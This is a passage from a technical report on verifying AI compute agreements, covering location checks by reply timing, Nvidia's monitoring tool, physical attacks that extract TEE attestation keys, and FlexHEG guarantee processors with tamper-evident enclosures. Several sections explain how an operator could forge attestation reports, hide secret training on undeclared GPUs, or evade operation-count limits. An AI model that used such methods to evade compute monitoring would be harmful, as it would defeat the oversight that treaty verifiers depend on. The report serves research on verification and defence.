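where ‖ means joining the data end to end. Both sign the running hash, so the Prover cannot later deny what it showed. In a commercial dispute, a court could order the Prover to open its files and compare them with the hashes. A government accused of breaking a treaty can simply refuse, and only the Prover holds the key to the auditor's detailed log. The threat of exposure is much weaker in that setting.

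Rowstron tried the auditor on the published code of 21 computer science papers, with five questions for each. Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. In a second round, Rowstron paired each codebase with a randomly chosen wrong paper. When asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results, the auditor correctly answered no every time. The other three questions concerned only the code (for instance, whether an average programmer would call it production quality), so their answers should have stayed the same, but 18 of the 63 changed. Rowstron describes this as less than 20%, which is right only as a share of all 105 answers; 29% of the answers to these three questions changed. The borderline cases changed most, but a treaty partner would want repeated audits of the same code to give the same verdict.

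These tests measured the language model's judgement but did not test the design's security. Rowstron emulated the TEE because the computer had no suitable one. The model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on Google's servers, so file contents left the auditor's machine. A small open model could run inside the TEE today, but its judgement would be poorer.

The Prover also chooses the files. Their hashes show what the auditor read, but not whether the site runs that code. To connect a verdict to a job, the Verifier would need evidence that program P in the job's attestation came from the audited files. Another TEE could provide this by compiling the files and signing the hashes of the source and the compiled program, much as the compression step does in *Attestable Audits*.

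### Measuring distance with a stopwatch

Attestation can also give a rough answer to where a chip is. Satellite positioning works badly for this, because the signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The alternative is to time a reply. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the GPU a fresh challenge. The GPU signs it with its built-in key, and the landmark measures how long the signed reply takes to return. The distance d to the chip then satisfies

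d ≤ v · (t − s) / 2

where t is the measured time, s is the shortest time in which the GPU could have signed, and v is the speed of the signal. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so every millisecond of the round trip allows 100 km of distance.

Suppose the operator declares that a GPU is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore gets a signed reply after 12 milliseconds. If the Verifier cautiously sets s to zero, the chip is within 1,200 km of the landmark. This rules out Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is about 2,000 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds over fibre.

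A 1,200 km limit rules out little nearby. A circle with that radius covers 4.5 million square kilometres, including Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City. If the GPU really is 30 km away, light needed only 0.3 milliseconds for the trip, and the other 11.7 milliseconds went on signing, network equipment and indirect cable routes. The Verifier can subtract only delay that it knows the operator couldn't avoid, because an operator who shortened any other delay could use the saved time to place the GPU farther away. Radio signals through air are also faster than light in fibre, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, which would extend the limit to 1,800 km, just short of Hainan.

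These errors all add delay, which can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make a distant chip reply sooner than the signal can travel. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow reply shows very little about where it is. Using landmarks in several cities would narrow the area, since the chip has to be within the maximum distance calculated for each one. Telling the declared building from another one a kilometre away would still require timing accurate to about 10 microseconds, so the method is far better suited to showing that a chip is outside China than that it is in a particular building. As Tee and Happel warned, the method also locates the signing key, which someone may have copied out of the chip.

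Checking location this way would at least be cheap. Transformer cites estimates by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars. They also estimate that the world would need 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks.

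### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, the estimate was supposedly about as accurate as looking up the location of an internet address, which is usually enough to identify the country. The product that followed, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

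Nvidia's monitoring software is mainly a maintenance tool. The operator installs a program on each server that sends Nvidia readings of power, temperature, utilisation, memory errors and the state of the links between chips. None of these readings identifies the AI model being run. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the program also collects attestation evidence, daily or on demand, and Nvidia's checking service returns a pass or a fail. Hopper GPUs get the monitoring without the attestation, so the information about an H100 comes only from software running on the operator's own server.

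The released version may not measure location. According to Nvidia, the service groups machines into zones by the site where the operator enrolled them, and Nvidia's description doesn't mention signal delay. If audits use those zones to establish location, they rely on another declaration by the operator.

In November 2026, Nvidia first made the tool compulsory for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported. Enrolment was otherwise voluntary at that point, and Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to supply their chips' locations for US government audits. The tool covered more than 100,000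 GPUs by then, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That would be about half the number at the example site. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not said when the requirement will start or how it will check locations.

Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. But US prosecutors allege that one smuggling ring used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). A replica without a genuine GPU could not sign a challenge, so inspectors would be much more likely to notice one if they asked each machine for an attestation.

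China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could serve as a back door into Chinese systems, TRT World reported. Nvidia replies that its monitoring software can only read data and that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors. Locating a chip by timing its replies requires none of those features. Nvidia publishes the monitoring software's source code, but a Chinese operator cannot settle the back-door question by reading it, because the GPU's firmware is mostly closed and the data go to an American company. In the United States, some critics of mandatory tracking argue that it would drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

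### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress would legally require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version. According to Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026 and the Senate put a companion version into its annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final defence package. It was not yet law in early December because Congress, which has passed a defence package every year for half a century, still had to pass this one.

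The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The choice matters because a signed reply to a landmark is a measurement, while an inventory can be little more than a list that the customer updates. The industry had earlier argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. The 2025 text allowed 180 days for implementation, far less than the two or three years a major chip redesign takes, so the first mechanisms would have to use keys and firmware that the chips already have.

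### When a chip gives no answer

All this evidence depends on someone requesting a report from a chip and receiving one. A GPU that is switched off cannot sign anything. Outside confidential mode, a GPU may still pass a firmware check, but no attested program ties its work to a signed record. A GPU in confidential mode can run an unlisted model without leaving attestation evidence if nobody requests a report on that job.

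Fleet Intelligence also lists only machines that the operator has added by installing the program on them. Machines can later be removed from the list, manually or automatically. Customers can download a signed inventory report, and the signature protects the list against later changes but does not reveal machines that the operator never added.

The Verifier can learn something from a chip's failure to report if it knows that the chip exists. Nvidia knows what it sold, so it can ask about a GPU that stops reporting. But GPUs often stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as breaking, going into storage or changing owners. The operator of the example site could train a secret model on eight of its 780 units, list those eight as awaiting repair, and provide genuine attestations for every job on the other 197,952 GPUs. Only a visit would expose the lie about the repairs, and a chip that the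 operator never declared would not prompt a visit.

An operator can also hide work on a chip that replies on schedule. The chip could pass its daily check at noon, serve attested requests until evening, then restart outside confidential mode and run other work overnight. Attested jobs show the minimum work the chip did, so they can't confirm the operator's declaration that it did nothing more. Shavit's random firmware snapshots would narrow this gap, but Nvidia's attestation works only on request.

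A Verifier could demand an attestation for every job and compare the total work attested with the most the chips could have done. It would need a reliable figure for the chips' top speed and other checks on the time left over. Even then, one unexplained hour a day on each of 200,000 GPUs would equal more than 8,300 GPUs running around the clock.

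## Does a trusted execution environment hold when the machine's owner is the adversary?

An attestation report is good evidence only if the signing key has stayed inside the chip and nobody can read or change the protected memory. AMD, Intel and Nvidia design their products to protect the key and memory from hostile software. They don't promise protection from someone who can open the server, and the operator of the 200,000-GPU site can open any server there.

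### Attacks that the vendors exclude

A vendor's threat model lists the attacks that a product is supposed to withstand. Intel described the limits of SGX on large servers in a 2021 paper. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects one program instead of a whole virtual machine. According to Intel, the memory encryption on these servers gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and does not prevent that attacker from altering the memory or putting old contents back. AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP puts physical attacks out of scope. Nvidia's threat model covers a probe on the link between CPU and GPU but excludes attacks that open the chip's package.

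These exclusions are reasonable for the hospital that rents a server, because nearly all the attackers it worries about would use software. The cloud company guards its buildings and would lose business if customers caught its technicians tampering with the machines they rent. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise notes that the recent attacks on memory require someone to install a device on the machine itself, which is harder in a closely guarded data centre.

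The guards at the site work for the Prover, the party the Verifier is checking. Nvidia's documentation describes one arrangement that is poorly suited to this kind of verification. It is meant for AI labs that run dedicated servers in someone else's facility, and it keeps the facility's owner outside the trust boundary while trusting the lab's own administrators and host software. If the lab is the Prover, the Verifier cannot assume those administrators are honest.

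### What physical access costs

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment needed to physically attack server memory. They built theirs for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, and say a hobbyist could do the same. Their attack followed two others from autumn 2025: WireTap, from an overlapping team at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. According to KU Leuven, Battering RAM used a module that cost less than 50 euros.

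All three place a small device between the processor and its memory modules. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described another physical attack, this time on the AMD Security Processor, which manages SEV-SNP's keys and reports.

| Finding | Platform | Access needed | Cost | What failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | The server's motherboard | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory | Out of scope for both; Intel recommends an integrity mode on newer CPUs |
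| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon CPUs, with DDR4 | The memory modules | About the same as TEE.fail | Secrecy of protected memory, including attestation keys | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 CPUs, with current DDR5 memory | The memory modules and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of protected memory; on Intel, also the authenticity of reports | Out of scope for both |
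| AMD firmware attack | Four series of EPYC server CPUs | Physical access | Not stated | Control over which code the Security Processor runs | Out of scope, but AMD released fixes |

TEE.fail matters most for AI servers, because Nvidia's confidential mode relies on TDX on Intel CPUs, and TDX servers use DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so software patches would not have prevented the attack. They also defeated a feature AMD had added to Zen 5 CPUs to stop earlier attacks of this kind, and recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

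Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD took the same position in its responses to Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) and TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and planned no mitigation for either attack.

The owner of a server already has both physical access to it and control of its operating system, a combination a burglar would struggle to get. The attack is also quick. It takes three minutes according to a press report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, and about 15 minutes according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post on TEEs run by unknown owners.

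Keys can also leak without anyone opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the root seed from which a chip derives its attestation keys. AMD ties each attestation key to a firmware version, so a report signed with an old key shows that the firmware is old. Someone with the root seed can derive the keys for newer versions too.

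### Why a forged report looks genuine

A remote Verifier sees only a message signed with a certified key, not the chip itself. An operator who has copied that key can write any report on an ordinary computer and give it a valid signature. The forum post describes a forged TDX report that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical. An operator who wanted to deceive a Verifier would fill in the expected measurements, and the Verifier could not then detect the forgery from the contents or the signature.

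An operator could not fake the whole site with one stolen key, because each certificate belongs to a particular machine and a Verifier that keeps a list would notice if one machine's certificate were used for a thousand machines. To hide training on eight of its 780 units, an operator would need keys from 256 servers. At 15 minutes each, that would take 64 hours, not counting the time to remove and reinstall the servers. This assumes that a laboratory attack works equally well on every machine, which nobody has shown, but an operator with months to prepare would have time for many failed attempts.

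This kind of theft also undermines deterrence. A covert adversary holds back because cheating carries some chance of exposure. Forging a report adds almost nothing to that chance, because only other evidence can reveal the forgery, such as a witness, a power reading or a record that contradicts the report.

Some blockchain networks already face this problem because they let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. They rely on the chip because they don't trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues showed that the operator of a machine in BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks for Ethereum, could extract secrets and trade ahead of other users without being detected. The demonstration used a non-production copy of BuilderNet, so it does not show that anyone has stolen money this way.

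The Secret network, another of their targets, shared one master key among all its machines, so breaking into one machine was enough to decrypt everyone's data. An audit system would have the same weakness if it gave many TEEs the same secret. In the *Attestable Audits* protocol, even a single TEE would be a risk if it sat in the developer's building, because the developer might be able to read the auditor's secret questions.

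### From the CPU's memory to the GPU's report

Chuang and colleagues did not read a GPU's memory or extract a GPU's key, so press reports that TEE.fail defeated the protections of all three chipmakers need qualifying in Nvidia's case. An H100 keeps its memory inside the package with the processor, so there is no slot for a device like the one used in TEE.fail.

The GPU's attestation failed because it relies on the CPU's attestation to cover the software that communicates with the GPU. With a forged CPU attestation, Chuang and colleagues could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Their jobs then passed the check while running without TEE protection.

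At the 200,000-GPU site, a GPU's report would therefore still show that a real Nvidia GPU with approved firmware had signed the Verifier's random number, but no longer that this GPU had done the job in question. The hash of the model is even weaker evidence, because it comes from a program in the CPU's virtual machine. An operator who can forge the CPU's report can claim that any approved model produced any answer.

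Better links between the two chips would make such substitution harder, but a link is only as trustworthy as the keys at each end. The GPU also has physical weak points. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a reply confirmed that a physical attack could expose the unencrypted traffic between Hopper GPUs, but added that the equipment for reading Nvidia's proprietary links may be hard to obtain. That offers some protection against a thief but much less against a state, and the $170,000 estimate for memory shows how quickly such barriers can fall.

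None of these papers reports anyone extracting the Device Identity Key from an Nvidia GPU. This does not establish that the key is safe, since few people may have tried, or those who succeeded may not have disclosed it.

### One company's word

Even if nobody could ever extract a key from a chip, a Verifier would still depend on the manufacturer, because whoever controls Nvidia's root signing key could certify a key that exists only in a file. Reports signed with that key would pass every check, so the Verifier could not tell from outside that no chip had produced them. A dishonest employee, a hacker or a court order could make this happen.

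Using another company's checking service doesn't remove the dependence on Nvidia. Intel says its Trust Authority service, which checks CPU and GPU evidence together, evaluates the CPU evidence itself but sends the GPU evidence to Nvidia's service. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the GPU's kernel module is the system's only open-source component, so outsiders can't look for a back door by reading the rest of the source code.

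Nvidia in turn depends on other companies to manufacture its chips and, on some boards, the controller that begins the chain of trust. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any verification built into chips. Cankaya's objection to a single chain of trust goes further. He expects rival states to doubt that vendors can resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

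In an agreement between the United States and China, the two problems would affect each government differently. If China were checking an American site full of Nvidia GPUs, it would have to trust an American company to certify reports about American operators, and it would mainly fear collusion between them. If the United States were checking a Chinese site with the same GPUs, it might trust Nvidia's certificates well enough, but physical attacks would matter more because Chinese operators would control the machines. If the Chinese site used Huawei chips, the United States would face both problems. A treaty would need repairs that satisfy both governments.

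### Revocation and updates

When a key leaks, its issuer can revoke the key's certificate, and checking programs will then reject any report signed with that key. This works only if someone discovers the leak. A careful operator would use a stolen key only to sign plausible reports about a machine it really owns, which would give the issuer no reason to revoke the certificate.

The issuer could also revoke every key that might have leaked. But TEE.fail affects TDX processors from the fourth generation of Xeon onwards, so revoking all their keys would leave even honest owners of those machines unable to produce an acceptable report. Revocation also gives power to the manufacturer's government, because a state whose chips depend on a foreign company's certificates could lose the ability to prove its compliance in the middle of a dispute.

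Updates can close holes in firmware and make future theft of a chip's secrets harder, but they can't protect secrets that have already been copied. AMD began releasing fixes for the Security Processor attack in November 2025, nine months before it published the bulletin. The fixed versions set a particular bit in the platform information, so a Verifier can refuse reports without that bit. However, an operator who had already obtained a chip's root seed could sign a report with the bit set, whatever firmware the chip was running.

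### Repairing the memory encryption

The memory attacks exploit a compromise that the vendors made for the sake of size and speed. In simplified form, current server CPUs store

C = E_K(a, m)

where m is the data, a its address in memory, K the key and C the encrypted result. If the same data returns to the same address, the same ciphertext appears, and an observer who sees the repetition learns something about the data. Intel's older SGX for personal computers added a value v that changed with every write:

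C = E_K(a, v, m)

The same data then looks different each time. Keeping track of v for every piece of memory takes space and time. The newer design let Intel raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. *TEE Anchor* says Intel discontinued the older version partly for performance reasons.

A full repair would need both varying encryption and a check that detects altered or outdated contents. Intel offers part of this on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, through an integrity mode that it recommends as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. But an integrity check detects only changes, so it does not detect TEE.fail, which reads memory without altering it. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update (a patch to a processor's built-in instructions) can change the encryption engine in current CPUs, so they expect this type of attack to remain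 possible for the foreseeable future. *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for the hardware to improve.

New CPUs with stronger memory encryption would restore much of the protection against the owner, who would have to attack the chip itself instead of the wires beside it. That takes more skill and risks destroying the chip. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack on the security processor and its fuses, where stronger memory encryption would not have helped.

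### Guarding the machines

Many users have responded to the 2025 attacks by asking where a machine is and who looks after it. Intel suggests that platform owners identify the machines whose certificates they hold, so that customers can tell whose physical protection they rely on. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) would tie a confidential virtual machine to a known data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its machines regardless of which company made the TEE. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which users list individual CPUs known to be in secure places and withhold secrets from all others. Several blockchain projects are implementing such checks.

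These checks suit a customer who trusts a cloud company and wants to confirm that the machine belongs to it. They help a Verifier much less, because the operator would be vouching for its own 200,000-GPU site, and its endorsement would only repeat the declaration that the Verifier is trying to test.

Attestation would become useful again if guards whom both sides trust watched every server. Guards can see a technician open a case, but they need attestation to tell which firmware a chip has loaded. Cankaya's design already depends on continuous physical monitoring, because nobody can yet make hardware that reliably reveals tampering by a highly capable adversary.

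The protection would have to start before the server reaches a guarded room, because a key copied earlier, such as in a warehouse, would still work there. The two sides would therefore need to track each CPU from the factory or replace the CPUs under joint supervision. The 25,000 servers at the example site are already installed and have always been in the operator's hands, so a new list of approved CPUs would not rule out earlier key theft.

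Sealed servers would need fewer guards. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the hardware that engineers still have to design and manufacture. A seal that reliably recorded every opening would restore some deterrence, because a theft that a remote Verifier cannot now detect would leave a broken seal. The seal would not prevent the theft, however. At this scale, technicians also open servers all the time to replace failed parts, so someone would have to watch those repairs to keep the operator from tampering during them. Cankaya considers seals a helpful extra layer but does not want to rely on them alone.

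### Opening the design

Baker and colleagues also call for thoroughly vetted open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection inside the chip. Makers of leading AI chips would then have to adopt these designs, and inspectors would need a way to compare a finished chip's scanned layout with the published design. The open-source Caliptra design covers only a small part of a GPU, and comparing layouts is still a research problem.

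Publishing a chip's design makes back doors easier to find, but a published design can be just as weak against physical attack as a secret one. If Intel had published the plans for its memory encryption, experts could have confirmed the repeating ciphertext sooner, but the finished processors would still have had it. The two sides would also have to certify each chip jointly, because otherwise one company would still hold the root signing key. And since an open design has to be built into new chips, it would not secure GPUs that are already installed.

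## What can a device fitted to a chip or server check?

Engineers could put a small open processor beside an existing GPU instead of waiting for GPUs with open designs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of system a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines the engineering.

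The design has two parts. A guarantee processor reads the data and instructions that pass between an accelerator and the rest of the machine, and checks them against rules that both sides have agreed on. A secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator and the guarantee processor, so that the operator can't rewire them unnoticed. If the accelerator has followed a rule, the guarantee processor signs a certificate confirming this. The Verifier receives the certificate, while the models and data stay inside.

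A guarantee processor would log even the work that a GPU does outside confidential mode, which attestation doesn't cover, provided that all the GPU's data passed through the processor. It would also have to infer less than most external monitoring does. Baker and colleagues note that methods which examine chips from outside have to infer what the chips are doing, which leaves room for evasion and imprecision.

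### One rule, from instruction to certificate

The rule that Petrie and Aarne work out in most detail limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) behind any result. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶. The guarantee processor is attached to an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. The count then works like this:

1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again, which clears its memory. Each interlock creates a new session number for itself and sets its count to zero.
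2. The CPU sends the accelerator a kernel, a short program that might multiply two large tables of numbers. The interlock adds the kernel's operations to its count. It could get the figure from the kernel's code, from the chip's performance counters or from a power reading.
3. When the accelerator sends results to another accelerator, its interlock attaches its whole log to the front of the data.
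4. The receiving interlock adds any source missing from its own log. For a source already in the log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
5. When a result leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor signs a certificate. This can contain the full log or only confirm that the total is below the limit.

In symbols, let Lⱼ(i) be the count that interlock j holds for source i. When data arrives from accelerator k, interlock j sets

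Lⱼ(i) = max( Lⱼ(i), Lₖ(i) )

for every source i, and the total behind its next output is the sum of Lⱼ(i) over all sources. The log needs a line for each source because a single running total would count some work twice. If accelerator A does 2,000 operations and passes the result to B, which does 1,000 and sends it back, a single total at A would reach 5,000. Separate lines give the correct figure of 3,000.

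Each line takes about 28 bytes, so a log for one 256-GPU unit would be about 7 kilobytes and one for all 200,000 GPUs would be 5.6 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider even 30 megabytes small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange. That is reasonable for training, but inference messages can be much smaller, so the log would add proportionally more traffic.

An operator could try to evade the limit by saving a half-trained model, restarting the count and loading the model as if it were fresh data. The interlock therefore logs a hash of everything that comes in from outside. An auditor can later confirm having inspected data with that hash, or the rule can require that the hash was on record some months before. With a three-month delay, a run of 10²⁷ operations would have to be split into ten runs with nine waits between them, which adds up to at least 27 months. (Petrie and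 Aarne count ten waits and get 30.)

The largest items coming into the example site would be the models. The Verifier could compare their hashes with the approved list to spot unlisted models.

The limit of 10²⁶ operations would itself catch less. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, the whole site could reach the limit in about six days, but one isolated unit would need 12 years. A count above the limit would therefore mean the operator had joined many units. Secret training on eight units could run for more than 18 months before reaching the limit, so the Verifier would need a much lower limit or a rule about the kind of work.

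### Checking the kind of work

A guarantee processor could use a classifier to detect training from patterns of power use, memory use and traffic, without any help from the operator. The classifier will miss some training and mistake some other work for training. An operator who doesn't fear exposure could keep adjusting a forbidden job until the classifier passed it. A covert adversary, who does fear exposure, would have to be more careful, because the Verifier could later run an improved classifier on the old logs.

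Petrie and Aarne would rather have the operator declare each operation as it happens. The guarantee processor would recompute a random sample and compare the answers. They suggest giving it about as much computing power as one of the 192 main processing blocks in a Blackwell GPU, enough to recheck roughly 0.5% of the work. A single false declaration would nearly always go undetected, but if the operator made 1,000, the processor would have a 99.5% chance of rechecking at least one. This assumes that the processor gets the true inputs and outputs.

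The declarations would total about 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, or 2 gigabytes per second for the site. No single device could store that for long, so many guarantee processors would have to share the analysis. Researchers would also have to write programs that reliably recognise training in a list of matrix multiplications. Petrie and Aarne think this would be the most significant breakthrough of the approaches they consider, but say it needs a lot of research before anyone can deploy it.

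### Where the guarantee processor could go

What a guarantee processor can read depends on where it connects.

| Location | What it can read | What it needs from manufacturers | Retrofit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on a processor already inside the GPU | Potentially everything in the GPU, including its memory | The chipmaker has to supply and sign the firmware | Not a retrofit device, because it adds no hardware, but it can reach installed chips |
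| Network card | Traffic between servers, and perhaps GPU memory | A compatible card, and support from the GPU if the card reads its memory | Yes |
| Separate board in the server | Power use and server settings, and perhaps GPU memory | A standard slot, and the same GPU support | Yes |
| Component beside the memory | Weights and other working data | New memory stacks and new accelerator packages | No |
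| The accelerator chip | Everything, with the least risk of false readings | A new chip design | No |

Each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, and at least some of them have access to the whole chip. New firmware for one of these would be quick to distribute, but the Verifier would have to trust a closed chip. Someone with physical access can also sometimes make a chip accept unsigned firmware by disturbing its voltage while it checks the signature.

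Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for an outside developer to modify. These cards already process up to 800 gigabits per second, and Amazon fits its own in its Nvidia racks. But an ordinary network card isn't a full interlock, because GPUs within a server exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the card, and the CPU sends them instructions over a separate connection. The enclosure would have to surround the whole server and treat its eight GPUs as one large accelerator. Every other cable into the enclosure would need similar monitoring.

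A network card can also read GPU memory directly, which would let it check the work inside the server. Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks these reads, so an operator can't use both until Nvidia changes the software. Each read request also passes through other components, and a sophisticated operator might use one of them to return false data.

The separate board could be a management module, which servers use to monitor power and control start-up. Many newer servers have this module on a replaceable card, so it could be swapped with little disruption. The board might also fit in a spare storage-drive slot. But the accelerator can work without sending anything through the board, which makes it easier to feed the board false readings.

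High-bandwidth memory, the stacks beside the processor that hold a model's weights, would be a better place to observe from. All leading accelerators use it, so one design might suit many of them. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Petrie for such a memory component. A memory maker such as Samsung would have to build the component, and it could not be added to a finished GPU.

### Verifying a rule and enforcing it

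A FlexHEG device can report whether the operator kept a rule, or it can stop the accelerator from breaking the rule. The kind of enclosure it needs depends on which of these it does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) also separates verification from enforcement in its taxonomy of 20 hardware mechanisms.

Verification needs only a tamper-evident enclosure. If the operator opens a server and the Verifier later finds the damage, the Verifier can reject that server's certificates and treat the opening as a violation. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* notes that one detected attempt defeats a covert adversary, who wants to avoid being caught, whereas in computer security the defender usually has to stop every attack.

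Enforcement has to work even against a government that no longer cares about being caught. Such a government could announce that it was leaving the agreement and open all 25,000 servers. The Verifier would learn nothing new from the broken seals, and the government would have 200,000 working GPUs. To prevent this, the enclosure would need a tamper response that permanently disabled the accelerator before anyone could disconnect the guarantee processor.

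Signing keys complicate this division. An operator who opened an enclosure in January and copied the key could forge certificates until an inspector looked at the seal in June. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the enclosure to wipe its keys whenever its sensors detect an intrusion. Petrie and Aarne add that each device could send a regular "all OK" signal, so that the Verifier could investigate any device that stopped sending it.

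*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) listed a self-disablement mechanism among the technical components, but Petrie and colleagues made permanent disablement optional. Retrofitted capacitors could damage the accelerator with a voltage surge. Thousands of one-time switches scattered through the chip are another option, but the chipmaker would have to include them from the start. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) tested detonation, with mixed results that depended on placement. Detonation also raises safety and permit problems.

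### Seals, cameras and meshes

The simplest tamper evidence comes from seals and cameras, which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear material. Data centres usually have cameras too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides jointly monitor the entrances where chips enter and leave, and rates the feasibility as high.

Petrie and Aarne cite research by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco as evidence that people can defeat some Cold War seals, but expect that doing this unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's accelerators would still be difficult. If the operator opens the 256 servers in its eight secret units, and inspectors examine 300 of the site's 25,000 servers at random, perfect seals would give the inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one opened server. If the operator can repair a seal well enough to fool them half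 the time, the chance falls to 79%. A weak seal is therefore still useful against tampering on that scale, but it offers far less protection against the theft of one key from one server.

An enclosure can also detect tampering electronically. In a conductive mesh, fine wires cover the inside of the walls and a circuit measures their electrical properties, which change if someone drills through the mesh or attaches a probe. *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2026) describes a circuit that sends a fast pulse along the mesh and uses the echoes as a fingerprint. The components cost less than €10, and the mesh can be an ordinary printed circuit board. The prototype detected every tampering attempt in testing, including attaching an oscilloscope probe and soldering tiny wires to the mesh.

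This is the best test result for a low-cost enclosure sensor, but it covers only the attacks tested. Even one false alarm per server per year would give guards at the example site 68 to investigate each day. If each alarm also destroyed the server's GPUs, the operator would lose more than 500 GPUs a day.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns small manufacturing differences into a secret key. The enclosure wall could serve as one. The device would measure the wall whenever it needed the key. A hole would change the measurement and so destroy the key, even without a battery. But measuring may take seconds, so a PUF might need faster sensors alongside it. The key also exists in ordinary circuits while the device uses it, and an attacker who could reach them might read it with a microscopic probe or a laser.

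PUFs are less suitable for enforcement. The key lost when a device is opened would have to protect something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware. One leaked copy of that firmware would then be enough to get every opened device working again.

### What exists so far

Some of the parts exist, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a full FlexHEG system on a modern AI server.

| Part | Progress |
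|---|---|
| Tamper-responsive enclosures for small security processors | On sale from IBM and Private Machines |
| Mesh monitoring | Working prototype, tested against several attacks |
| Guarantee processor that measures power from outside | Prototype |
| Enclosure for AI accelerators | In development at TamperSec, a start-up |
| Interlock in a network card, with the operation count | Design on paper |
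| Automatic checks of declared operations | Research proposal |

Commercial security processors guard cryptographic keys. In early 2025, four of them held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken those four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still expect a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they find the cost of each attack hard to estimate.

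Enclosures for AI hardware are at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues cite TamperSec's website (Happel 2026) for tamper-proof accelerator enclosures. A job advertisement posted by jonathan h on LessWrong claims that TamperSec's product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, and mentions sensor layers and conductive traces. These are a company's claims about its own product, so a treaty partner would want independent experts to attack it before relying on it. Another team reports in PL Network's directory that it has demonstrated prototypes of open tamper-proof hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere.

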